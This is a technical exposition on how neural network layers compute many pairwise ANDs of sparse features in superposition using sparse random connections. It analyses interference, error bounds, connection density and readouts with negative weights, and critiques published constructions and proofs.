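# Computing in superposition with sparse random connections

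## Features, neurons and connections: what the constructions assume

Computation in superposition lets a neural network evaluate more functions of its input than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of them. The answers are usually approximate, and the method assumes that only a few of the properties the network tracks are present at once. The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms that trained networks run. Studying one neuron at a time is not enough to understand a network that computes this way. The theory dates from 2024, when *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues) and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) gave mathematical constructions. Several of the constructions rely on sparse random connections. Each neuron reads a small random subset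 of the inputs, and the network recovers a function of two inputs from the neurons that read both.

### Neurons and the AND of two features

A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". In these constructions, a feature equals 1 when the property is present, in which case it is called active, and 0 when the property is absent. The number of features is m, and the largest number active on any one input is s.

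A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (the weight), adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer consists of d neurons that take the same inputs. The rest of the network receives only their outputs, called activations. A readout is a fixed weighted sum of these activations, plus a constant if needed, meant to equal one feature or the output of one logic gate.

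One neuron can compute the AND of two features x and y, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If both inputs have weight 1 and the bias is −1, the neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1). The sum x + y − 1 is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0 and leaves the other two values unchanged.

Hänni and colleagues call the task of computing the AND of every pair of features at once universal AND, or U-AND. A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own. Most of those neurons would be inactive at any one time. If ten of the 1,000 features are active, only 45 of the ANDs equal 1, and every other neuron outputs 0. Superposition takes advantage of this sparsity to compute the ANDs with fewer neurons.

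The ReLU is essential here, because a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant can't come closer than 1/4 to the AND in all four cases. The sum (x + y)/2 − 1/4 achieves this bound, with an error of exactly 1/4 in each case. For any such sum, the value at (1,1) plus the value at (0,0) equals the value at (1,0) plus the value at (0,1). For the AND, these two totals differ by 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or more. A layer therefore needs an error below 1/4 to improve on a weighted sum of its inputs.

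### Storing more features than dimensions

The activations of d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space. If each feature has its own coordinate, which makes the input basis-aligned, the space holds at most d features. A network can store more by giving each feature a direction and adding up the directions of the active features. Only d directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed tolerance, on the order of log m dimensions are enough for m features, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d.

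Superposition causes interference, the part of a readout that comes from features other than the wanted one. Two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, either positively or negatively. With s features active, these overlaps add up to interference of about √(s/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this estimate. For example, ten active features in 1,000 dimensions produce interference of about 0.1.

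In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that networks learn such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. Their opening example had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions, and the ReLU removed much of the resulting small interference. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved when a readout of this type identifies exactly the active features. If the directions are suitably spread, it succeeds for every combination of up to order √d active features. If the active features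 are chosen at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to order d/log m of them.

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, with two features x and y stored in the single number h = x − y. ReLU(h) returns x and ReLU(−h) returns y, both exactly, unless x and y are active together. Then h is 0, the same as when neither is active. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one input in ten thousand. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout of h accounts for only half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

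All these models output the same features they take in. Storing features requires a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Computing produces values that no readout of the stored vector could supply accurately, such as the AND of two features, and it requires more resources. For broad classes of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, Adler and Shavit prove that computing g new features takes at least on the order of √(g log g) neurons and g log g parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that this bound applies to a network design that must handle every task in a large family, given the right parameters. A particular function, such as U-AND with its fixed list of gates, can require fewer neurons and parameters.

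### When a layer has computed a feature

Hänni and colleagues use a strict standard for what a layer makes available. Let a(z) be the vector of activations on input z, and let f(z) be the value of a feature, 0 or 1. The layer represents f ε-linearly if there is a readout r such that

|r · a(z) − f(z)| < ε for every allowed input z.

The definition permits a constant term in the readout. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) adopts the definition unchanged. The readout's error must be at most ε on every input. Elhage and colleagues instead trained their networks on average squared error, which can be low even when the network makes a large mistake on a rare input. If ε is at most 1/2, one can recover the exact value of the feature by checking whether the readout exceeds 1/2.

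Linear separability is a more familiar but weaker standard. It requires only a readout that is higher on every input where the feature is 1 than on every input where it is 0. The gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small, so separability is a poor foundation for further computation. Hänni and colleagues correctly claim that two separable features can have an AND that no further layer makes separable, but their printed example is wrong.

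The inputs in the example are the points (u, v) of a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is "u > 0" and the other is "v > 0". Both hold exactly when the smaller of the two numbers is positive. A ReLU layer can compute the smaller number, because min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v), and u = ReLU(u + 1) − 1 on this square. So the AND of the two features is separable after one layer.

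Changing the second feature to "v ≥ 0", so that it includes its own boundary, repairs the example. Suppose some readout of a ReLU layer separated the AND. The AND is 1 at (1/2, 0) and 0 at the origin, so the readout must be higher at (1/2, 0). Every readout of a ReLU layer is continuous, so for small δ > 0 the readout at (1/2, −δ) is close to its value at (1/2, 0), and the readout at (δ, 0) is close to its value at the origin. But the AND is 0 at (1/2, −δ) and 1 at (δ, 0). For small enough δ, the readout is therefore higher on an input where the AND is 0 than on one where it is 1, which is a contradiction. Adding neurons does not help, because the argument uses only continuity.

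Even the unrepaired example is useless for precise computation, because it contains arbitrarily close inputs on which the AND differs. No continuous readout can have an error bound smaller than 1/2 across all of them.

Features with an ε-linear representation can be composed. Suppose the AND neuron from above, with bias −1, receives the readouts of two such features. Each readout is off by less than ε, so their sum is off by less than 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's output is within 2ε of the true AND. A second layer can build on the first, but with an error bound twice as large. Without error correction, a bound of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six such layers, which is too loose to tell 0 from 1. Any construction therefore has a noise budget, which is the total interference it can tolerate before a readout or the next layer gives a wrong answer.

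### Three meanings of "sparse"

The literature uses "sparse" to describe the inputs, the weights and the way neurons carry a feature. A network can have any one of these properties without the others.

Activation sparsity is a property of the data and means that s is small. Superposition always depends on it, because only active features cause interference. Activation sparsity does not require any connections to be missing. Li and colleagues draw every coordinate of every feature direction from a Gaussian distribution, so practically none is zero, and they assume only that the active features are a small share of the total.

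Connection sparsity means that most weights are zero, so a neuron receives no input from most features, whether or not they are active. A network with sparse connections could still be given inputs on which half the features are active, and the interference could then easily exceed the noise budget.

Sparse weights do not imply that only a few neurons carry each feature. If each of 100,000 neurons reads 1% of the features, every feature still reaches about 1,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues expect few features to be confined to a handful of neurons in networks that use superposition heavily. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network that gives each feature a short binary codeword, a pattern of neurons that respond to it. Shi and colleagues report that each codeword uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons.

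Of these properties, only a small s is essential to the constructions, and it is uncertain whether real networks have it. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. They also think it plausible that many features take more than two values, a case their proofs do not cover.

### Density and fan-in on a small network

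The connection density p is the probability that a given neuron reads a given feature with a nonzero weight. In a network with m features and d neurons, a neuron's fan-in, the number of features it reads, is about mp, and about pd neurons read each feature. The table shows a small network with m = 6 features, A to F, and d = 4 neurons, where a 1 marks a connection of weight 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
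|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table has 12 of 24 possible connections, so p = 1/2. Each neuron reads mp = 3 features, and each feature is read by pd = 2 neurons. The shared readers of a pair of features are the neurons that read both, and n is their number. Under independent random wiring, a neuron reads both features with probability p², so n is about p²d, which is 1 for this network. In the table's hand-picked wiring, 12 of the 15 pairs have one shared reader and the other three (A with F, B with E, C with D) have none.

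If every neuron has the bias −1, as in the AND neuron, and only features A and B are active, neuron 1 outputs 1 and the others output 0. The activations are the same if only A and C, or only B and C, are active, so no readout can tell these three pairs apart. No neuron receives both C and D, so when only those two are active, all four neurons output 0, as they would on an empty input, and no readout can recover the AND of C and D from the layer.

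Four neurons therefore fail at fifteen gates because some pairs of features have no neuron that reads both, and the pairs that have one share it with other pairs. In a larger layer with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and a density of 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 features, and a typical pair has about 100 neurons that read both. But each of those neurons also reads about 98 other features, any of which may be active, and the layer has 499,500 gates to compute, about 50 per neuron. If each neuron may read only a few features, can the network still compute more gates than it has neurons, and with what error?

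## Computing every pairwise AND with random subsets

A layer can compute far more gates than it has neurons, even if each neuron reads only a small share of the features, provided that few features are active at once. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni described such a layer in a January 2024 forum write-up, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and Hänni and colleagues stated it as a theorem later that year. Random wiring gives every pair of features a set of neurons that read both. Each of those neurons also responds to many other pairs, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the average over the set is close to the AND of the pair they share.

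### The layer and its readout

The input is basis-aligned. Each weight from a feature to a neuron is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If N of the features connected to a neuron are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(N − 1), so it fires only when at least two of them are active.

This is the AND neuron of the previous section with extra inputs attached. For a neuron that reads both x and y, the total before the ReLU is

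(x + y − 1) + T,

where T is the number of other active features that the neuron reads. If T is 0, the output is exactly the AND of x and y. Anything above 0 is interference.

The readout for the pair is the average output of its n shared readers, with weight 1/n on each of them and 0 on every other neuron. Shi and colleagues note that choosing these weights requires knowing the wiring. Each pair has its own readout, and all the readouts use the same layer. Vaintrob and colleagues expect later components to take whichever ANDs they need directly from the neurons, and don't assume that a real network has a further layer wide enough to hold all the results.

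### How many neurons read one, two or three features

A neuron reads one given feature with probability p, two given features with probability p² and three with probability p³. Multiplying by d gives the expected number of neurons of each kind. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, which gives the values in the last column.

| Features that the neuron reads | Expected number of neurons | With p = log²m/√d |
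|---|---|---|
| x | pd | √d · log²m |
| x and y | p²d | log⁴m |
| x, y and z | p³d | log⁶m/√d |

The layer cannot compute the AND of a pair with no shared readers, so the average number of shared readers per pair must be well above zero. An average of a few is not enough, because random wiring spreads them unevenly. With an average of five, about 0.7% of pairs would have none, which is some 3,400 pairs for 1,000 features. The average has to exceed about 13 before the expected number of pairs without shared readers falls below one.

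A pair of features needs several shared readers for the averaging to work. If it has only one, and that neuron also reads a third active feature, the readout is off by 1. With 25 shared readers, a third active feature read by one of them changes the readout by 1/25.

The triple count measures how often such accidents happen, because a third feature z can disturb the AND of x and y only at neurons that read all three. On average, these neurons are a fraction p³d/(p²d) = p of the pair's shared readers, so the triple count is small relative to the pair count exactly when the wiring is sparse. The formula for p meets both requirements as m grows, because the number of shared readers, log⁴m, increases while p shrinks towards zero, as long as √d grows faster than log²m.

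### Both features on, one on, or neither

Suppose first that x and y are both on. Then x + y − 1 equals 1, and each shared reader outputs 1 + T, so the readout is 1 plus the average of T. At most s − 2 other features are active, and each connects to a fraction p of the shared readers on average, so the expected error is at most (s − 2)p.

If only x is on, x + y − 1 equals 0 and each shared reader outputs T. The correct answer is 0, but these neurons are at their firing threshold, so a single other active feature is enough to make one fire. Up to s − 1 other features can be active, so the expected error is up to (s − 1)p, the worst of the three cases.

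When neither x nor y is on, the total is T − 1, so a neuron that reads both fires only if it also reads at least two active features. The expected error from these false contributions is about s(s − 1)p²/2 for small p, far below the error when only one of x and y is on.

All the weights are 0 or 1, so interference can only add to the readout, and false contributions do not cancel out. Averaging over more shared readers makes the readout steadier, but its expected value is still too high by up to (s − 1)p. Only a lower density reduces this excess, although subtracting a constant (s − 1)p/2 from the readout centres the expected errors around zero and halves the largest of them.

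Hänni and colleagues' published proof is slightly rougher than this. It treats "both on" and "one on" together, allowing for s − 2 other active features when there may be s − 1, and it assumes that each disturbed neuron has the largest interference any neuron could have. This gives a bound of order s²p instead of (s − 1)p. For fixed s, the two differ only by a constant factor.

### A layer of 10,000 neurons

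Suppose there are d = 10,000 neurons and m = 1,000 features, with at most s = 4 features active and a density of p = 0.05. Each neuron reads about 50 features, so it reads both features in about 1,250 pairs. About 500 neurons read any given feature, about 25 read both features in a given pair, and about 1.25 read all three in a given triple.

Suppose features A and B have exactly 25 shared readers. Of these 25 neurons, suppose one also reads C, two read D, one reads E and one reads F, all five being different neurons. This is an average overlap for four other features.

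- If A, B, C and D are active, 22 of the neurons output 1 and the three that read C or D output 2. The readout is (22 + 6)/25 = 1.12.
- If A, C, D and E are active, the four neurons that read C, D or E output 1 and the other 21 output 0. The readout is 4/25 = 0.16, where the correct answer is 0.
- If C, D, E and F are active, none of the 25 neurons reads two of them. All of them output 0, and the readout is exactly right.

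Averaging over all possible wirings gives the values below. The scatter is the standard deviation of the readout for a pair with 25 shared readers.

| Active features | Output of a shared reader | Expected readout | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1 + T | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| A and three others | T | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Four others | T − 1, or 0 if T = 0 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives a general formula for the variance of this readout, βsp(1 − p)/(p²d), where the constant β accounts for the effect of the ReLU. With only A on, the ReLU changes nothing, so β is 1. Setting s to 3, for the three other active features, gives a variance of 0.0057, and its square root is the 0.08 in the table. The formula describes the scatter around the expected readout but leaves out the offset of 0.15, which is the larger error here.

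The typical errors are well below 1/4, the lowest error that a weighted sum of the inputs can achieve without any neurons. Adding a constant of −0.075 to the readout reduces the largest expected error to 0.075 for all 499,500 gates.

The results are also in superposition. On an input with four active features, six ANDs equal 1, and about 140 of the 10,000 neurons fire. Their activations are roughly the sum of six patterns, one for each true AND. The pattern for a pair is 1 on each of its shared readers and 0 elsewhere. The patterns of two pairs with a feature in common, such as A with B and A with C, overlap in about 1.25 of their 25 neurons. Pairs with no feature in common overlap in 0.06 neurons on average. The patterns are therefore nearly orthogonal, like the directions in the previous section, but they represent ANDs instead of input features.

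### The theorem and its width

Hänni and colleagues state the general result for a fixed number s of active features and a fixed error ε. For large m, there is a single layer that ε-linearly represents the AND of every pair, on every input with at most s active features, and its width is of order

d = log⁸m/ε².

The width grows much more slowly than the number of features, m. Squaring m from a million to a trillion multiplies log⁸m by only 256. For large enough m, the layer has fewer neurons than there are features, let alone pairs of features. Adler and Shavit's lower bound does not rule this out, because U-AND is a single fixed task.

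The theorem covers every pair and every allowed input, so the expected counts alone do not prove it. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability that a sum of independent yes-or-no draws falls far from its mean. For a pair with an expected log⁴m shared readers, the chance that the actual number differs by more than log³m is at most 2·exp(−log²m/3). As m grows, this falls below 1/m³, or 1/m to any other fixed power. There are fewer than m³ pairs and triples, so with high probability all their counts stay close to their means, and the average errors computed above hold for all inputs at once. Since a random wiring works with high probability, a working layer must exist.

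The exponent 8 is larger than necessary. The worst-case error is of order p = log²m/√d, but the last step of the printed proof replaces this with the weaker bound log⁴m/√d, and requiring that bound to be below ε gives d = log⁸m/ε². Requiring (s − 1)p to be below ε instead gives a width of order s²log⁴m/ε², with the same wiring and readout. The Chernoff argument still works at that width because p is a small constant and each triple has an expected p·log⁴m readers, enough for the count to stay close to its mean.

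### ANDs of more than two features

The same idea extends to the AND of k features. Hänni and colleagues change the bias from −1 to −k + 1, so that a neuron fires only when at least k of its features are on, and the readout averages the neurons that read all k features of a gate. Such neurons are rarer, since a neuron reads k given features with probability p^k. To keep enough of them, the density must rise to p = log²m/d^(1/k), which leaves an expected log^(2k)m neurons per gate.

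Interference is greater for ANDs of more than two features. The worst case is an input on which k − 1 of the gate's features are on, because any other active feature then activates the gate's neurons that also read it. The expected error is up to (s − k + 1)p, with a larger p than before. In the layer of 10,000 neurons, a density of 0.05 leaves only 1.25 neurons per triple, which is too few to average over. Raising the density to 0.136 gives each triple 25 neurons, but with four active features the expected false readout rises to 0.27. At a density of 0.05, getting 25 neurons per triple would require a layer of 200,000 neurons.

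Hänni and colleagues give the width for ANDs of k features as k/ε², up to powers of log m, but their construction does not achieve this dependence on ε when k is above 2. When k − 1 of a gate's features and one other feature are on, the error is at least p. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires p = log²m/d^(1/k) to be below ε, so the width d must exceed (log²m/ε)^k. For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, this bound includes a factor of 1/ε³ = 1,000, compared with 1/ε² = 100 in the stated width. The width is still only a power of log m when k and ε are fixed, so the extension holds in that weaker sense. Vaintrob and colleagues had already pointed out that denser connections make the interference shrink more slowly.

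Any logical function of a few features can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of several sizes. The exclusive or of x and y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on, equals x + y − 2xy, where xy is the AND. The majority of three features equals xy + xz + yz − 2xyz. A single readout can compute such a sum directly from the neurons, so one layer can replace a small circuit with several layers of gates.

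Each output of a circuit with L layers of two-input gates depends on at most 2^L inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore place blocks of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 up to 2^L. Three layers of gates need seven blocks, for ANDs of two to eight features. They state the theorem for inputs in superposition, which need a wider layer, but they combine the ANDs in the same way. None of the listed blocks is for single features, which sums like x + y − 2xy also need. A neuron with a bias of −1 or lower outputs 0 when x is the only active feature, so these blocks cannot supply x by itself. An extra block with bias 0 would supply the single features, as would a readout with direct access to the input.

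Errors add up in these sums. If each AND has an error of up to ε, the majority of three can be wrong by 5ε, because the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 5. The error can be much larger for parity, which is 1 when an odd number of features are on. Parity of eight features takes only three layers of exclusive-or gates, but the absolute values of the coefficients in its weighted sum add up to 3,280. Guaranteeing an error below 1/2 would require each AND to be accurate to about 0.00015. One layer can in principle compute any small circuit, but the number of neurons needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

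### What the result means at finite size

The theorem applies "for large m", and the layer of 10,000 neurons is too small for it. The layer's errors are low on average, but not on every allowed input. For a pair with 25 shared readers, as before, about seven of the other 998 features each have at least five readers among those 25. An input with one member of the pair and three of those seven features gives a false readout of at least 15/25 = 0.6. When the three other features are chosen at random, the readout exceeds 1/2 only about once in 12,000 times, so these errors would barely affect the average.

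About three of the 499,500 pairs are worse off, with six or fewer shared readers. When a pair has six, about 30 other features are each read by two of those six neurons. If one member of the pair is active along with three of these 30 features, the readout can be 6/6 = 1. A true AND with nothing else active gives the same value, so no threshold can separate the two cases. More neurons at the same density would bring the worst inputs closer to the average ones.

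The formula for p isn't useful at this size either. With natural logarithms, log²m is about 48 for 1,000 features, so the formula gives p = 0.48 for 10,000 neurons. The expected false readout with one feature on would then be 1.4. For the formula to give a density of 0.05, the network would need about 910,000 neurons, nearly twice as many as one neuron per pair. The example works as well as it does on average because it uses 25 shared readers instead of the roughly 2,300 that the formula gives.

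Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, and they conclude that the result needs an explicit analysis at finite width before it can yield practical estimates. Dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 gives a width of 2.5 × 10¹², five times the number of pairs. The naive design with one neuron per pair would be smaller and exact.

Most of that figure comes from the loose last step in the proof, however. With a density of 0.025 and log₂⁴m (about 158,000) shared readers per pair, the layer needs about 2.5 × 10⁸ neurons. With four active features, the largest expected error is 0.075. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose a pair and a third feature, but with this many shared readers even the worst choice should have only about 15% more overlap than average, which keeps every error below 0.1. So at a million features the construction needs 2,000 times fewer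 neurons than there are pairs, though 2.5 × 10⁸ is still a very wide layer.

These estimates depend heavily on s, which is fixed in the theorem while m grows. At a density of 0.05, the expected false readout reaches 0.5 once 11 features are active. Adding the best constant term still leaves an error of 0.25, which is no better than a weighted sum of the inputs. Doubling s while keeping the same error requires halving the density, which takes four times as many neurons to keep the same number of shared readers.

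The theorem also concerns weights designed by hand. Shi and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that training would find such weights, or that a readout fitted to finite data would match the one built from the wiring. Vaintrob and colleagues expected any real network using something like their construction to differ from it in important ways, in order to have low error at finite size. When Newgas trained small networks on the same task, the networks developed dense wiring, in which every neuron receives input from every feature.

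## How the error depends on the density of connections

The density of 0.05 in the layer of 10,000 neurons was a compromise. With denser connections, more neurons read both features of a given pair, so the readout can average over more neurons, but each neuron also reads more unrelated features. Varying the density p shows how much each effect contributes to the error. Most of the error added by dense connections comes from the averaging readout. A readout that also uses negative weights removes this error, and even a layer in which every neuron reads every feature can then compute the ANDs.

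### Offset and scatter

The averaging readout is least accurate when x is on, y is off and s − 1 other features are on. Its expected value is then (s − 1)p instead of 0.

On these inputs each shared reader outputs T, the number of other active features that it reads, which has a variance of (s − 1)p(1 − p). Averaging over n shared readers divides this variance by n. Since n is about p²d, the scatter of the readout from pair to pair is

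√((s − 1)(1 − p)/(pd)), or roughly √(s/(pd)).

This is the square root of the variance from Newgas's formula. A higher density makes each neuron noisier in proportion to p, but increases the number of shared readers in proportion to p². The scatter therefore falls as the density rises, while the offset (s − 1)p grows.

The table gives both errors for 10,000 neurons and four active features, assuming that the pair has the average number of shared readers. The chance that a pair has no shared reader is about e^(−p²d). The last column is for a typical pair in a layer with 1,000 features, with the three other active features chosen to make the error as large as possible.

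| Density p | Shared readers n | Mean error | Scatter | Chance of no shared reader | Error on the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.6 |

At a density of 0.01, about 184,000 of the 499,500 pairs have no shared reader, so the layer cannot compute their ANDs. At 0.02, about 9,100 such pairs remain. At 0.05 there are almost certainly none, and adding more connections beyond that only reduces the scatter.

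A constant term in the readout can halve the largest mean error, as in the previous section. Minimising the sum of the squared scatter and the squared remaining offset then gives a best density of

p = (2/((s − 1)d))^(1/3),

which is about 0.04 for this layer, with 16 shared readers per pair. At the best density both errors shrink only as 1/d^(1/3). Reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many neurons, whereas a pure averaging error of order 1/√d would need only a hundred times as many.

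### Typical and worst-case error

Sparse connections produce occasional large errors, while dense connections produce a predictable offset. The mean and the scatter don't show this difference. At a density of 0.02, the readout for a pair with four shared readers is exact on about 78% of the hard inputs, because none of those four neurons reads any other active feature. On the remaining 22%, it is wrong by at least 1/4. At a density of 0.1, the readout is almost never exact, but it nearly always lies between 0.15 and 0.45.

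The density that minimises a loss averaged over inputs can therefore differ from the density that best meets the ε-linear standard. The sparsest layer in the table has the smallest mean error and by far the largest worst-case error. Its single shared reader also reads about ten other features, and if three of them are active along with x, the readout is 3 instead of 0.

Li and colleagues found that even two ways of counting mistakes on random inputs lead to different requirements. In their model, m features lie along random Gaussian directions in d dimensions, and one threshold unit per pair decides from the stored vector whether both features are on. This is a related but different problem, since the input is already in superposition and each gate has its own unit. With the threshold halfway between "one on" and "both on", and log s small compared with log m, d must be 16s·log m for the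 expected number of wrong gates to vanish, but only 8s·log m for every gate to be right with probability approaching 1.

The factor of two arises because gates share features. Each gate's interference is the sum of two feature readings, and there are only m readings to combine. If the interference at each gate were independent, the largest value among the gates with one feature on would be about √2 times what it actually is. When one reading is unusually high, it causes errors at many gates at once. A rare bad draw therefore adds many errors to the expected count, even though most draws produce none.

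Moving the threshold closer to "both on" divides both requirements by four, because far more gates have one feature on than two, so the gates with one on need the larger margin. The constant term in the averaging readout uses a similar imbalance. Both criteria are less strict than an error bound on every allowed input, because a layer can be right on almost every random input and still fail on inputs chosen with knowledge of the wiring.

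### The claim of an error near 1/√d

At the connection density Hänni and colleagues chose, the readout error does not keep falling towards zero as the layer grows. Their proof for random subsets concludes with an error of order log⁴m/√d, which would keep falling if it held at every width.

With p = log²m/√d, the number n of neurons that read both features in a pair stays at about log⁴m however wide the layer is. The expected number that read all three features in a given triple is log⁶m/√d, which drops below 1 once d exceeds log¹²m. The proof treats this expected number as the actual count, which must be a whole number. Beyond that width, most triples have no neuron that reads all three features, but some do as long as any neuron reads at least three features. If a neuron reads x, y and z, the readout for x and y is wrong by at least 1/n when x and z are on and y is off. The worst-case error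 therefore stays at about 1/log⁴m even as neurons are added.

The theorem still guarantees a layer with a small error, because it fixes ε first and uses a width of order log⁸m/ε², at which each triple has an expected ε·log²m readers. For large m, that is enough to keep the counts close to their means. Only the rate at which the error shrinks in very wide layers fails. With natural logarithms and a million features, the floor matters only beyond about 5 × 10¹³ neurons, where it is about 1/36,000.

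Choosing another density improves the rate, but not to 1/√d. If p is below 1/d^(1/3), a pair has at most about d^(1/3) shared readers, so one unlucky triple causes an error of at least 1/d^(1/3). If p is above 1/d^(1/3), the average error, (s − 1)p, is at least that large. A constant term can at most halve these errors. So for random 0/1 wiring with the averaging readout, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than about 1/d^(1/3). A density slightly above 1/d^(1/3) achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, because each triple then has enough readers for its count to be close to the mean.

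### A readout with negative weights

The offset (s − 1)p is the same for every pair, and other neurons in the same layer can be used to estimate it. Suppose x is on and y is off. A neuron that reads x but not y outputs T, exactly as a shared reader does. Subtracting the average of these neurons from the average of the shared readers cancels the offset. To cancel it for every kind of input, the readout needs four groups of neurons:

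(average of neurons that read both x and y) − (average of those that read only x) − (average of those that read only y) + (average of those that read neither).

The table shows the expected output of each group at a density of 0.05, with four features active in total.

| Group | Neurons | Only x on | Neither on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both | 25 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 1.100 |
| Reads only x | 475 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
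| Reads only y | 475 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| Reads neither | 9,025 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| Combined readout | | 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |

When x or y is off, the four averages cancel to zero at any density of connections. If y is off, a connection to y has no effect, so neurons connected to both x and y behave on average like those connected only to x, and neurons connected only to y behave like those connected to neither. The averages therefore cancel in pairs. The same argument applies with x and y swapped.

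In the same readout, each neuron's weight is, up to a common factor, (w₁ − p)(w₂ − p), where w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's connections to x and y, each 0 or 1. This weight is positive for neurons that read both features or neither, and negative for neurons that read only one. Newgas uses the same four groups, with the same signs, to explain how a dense layer with two weight values can compute an AND.

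When both features are on, the readout should be 1, but its expected value is (1 − p)^(s−2), or 0.9025 in the table. This is the probability that a neuron reads none of the other s − 2 active features. If a neuron reads at least one of them, its total is at or above the firing threshold whether or not it reads x and y, so its output is the sum of its inputs. A sum has no AND term, so the four averages cancel, and only neurons without other active inputs contribute to the expected value. With the raw weights (w₁ − p)(w₂ − p), the expected total over the layer is d·p²(1 − p)^s.

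Dividing the readout by (1 − p)^(s−2) restores the value to 1 but also magnifies the noise. When only x is on, the scatter before the division is close to √((s − 1)/(pd)), almost the same as for the averaging readout. The next table gives the results for 10,000 neurons and four active features.

| Density p | Reading of a true AND before rescaling | Scatter after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
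| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The best density is now about 1/(2s − 3), which is 0.2 for four active features. When s is large, it is close to 1/(2s), so a neuron reads about half an active feature on average, and the scatter is about 2.3·s/√d. Unlike the best density for averaging, this one does not depend on the width, so the number of neurons that read any given triple of features increases as the layer grows. For fixed s and a number of features polynomial in d, the worst-case error falls as 1/√d up to a logarithmic factor. In the layer of 10,000 neurons with a density of 0.2, the worst choice of three other features gives a typical pair an error of about 0.3, half the averaging readout's error at its better densities.

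The cancellation relies on the factor (1 − p)^(s−2), which is correct only when exactly s features are active. If fewer can be active, the reading for a true AND varies with their number. At a density of 0.1, a readout scaled for four active features gives 1 when four are active and 1.23 when only x and y are. A threshold at 1/2 still separates true from false ANDs, but the ε-linear standard requires the value to be accurate. The averaging readout has the same problem, since its reading for a true AND varies from 1 to 1.2.

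Combining two densities in one layer removes most of this error. Suppose half the neurons have density p and the other half 2p, and we subtract the second half's signed readout from twice the first half's. The expected readings for two, three and four active features are then 1, 1 and 1 − 2p². With p = 0.1, the error from not knowing how many features are active is 0.02. But the readout is noisier, with the scatter rising to about 0.17 for the same total of 10,000 neurons.

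### Moving the firing threshold

With a bias of −1, dense 0/1 connections fail when many features are active. If 100 features are active and the density is 1/2, a typical neuron is connected to 50 of them, and the chance that it is connected to none except x and y is 1/2⁹⁸. Its total is almost always far above the threshold, so the ReLU just passes the sum on.

Changing the bias to about −sp, the negative of the typical total, brings the neurons back to the point where the ReLU bends. The signed readout works as before, except that the contributing neurons are now those whose other inputs bring them exactly to the bend. Their share is about 1/√(2πsp(1 − p)), which falls far more slowly than (1 − p)^s. Dividing the noise by this share gives a scatter of about 1.5·s/√d if sp(1 − p) is well above 1.

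If there are enough active features and each layer has a suitable bias, the error does not depend on the density p of connections. For example, a layer at density 1/2 has the same error as one at density 1/10. Removing connections therefore adds almost no error until the density falls to about 1/s. When the density is much lower than 1/s, a neuron is usually connected to no active features, a bias of −1 is suitable, and the noise is √(s/(pd)), which grows as 1/√p as the density falls.

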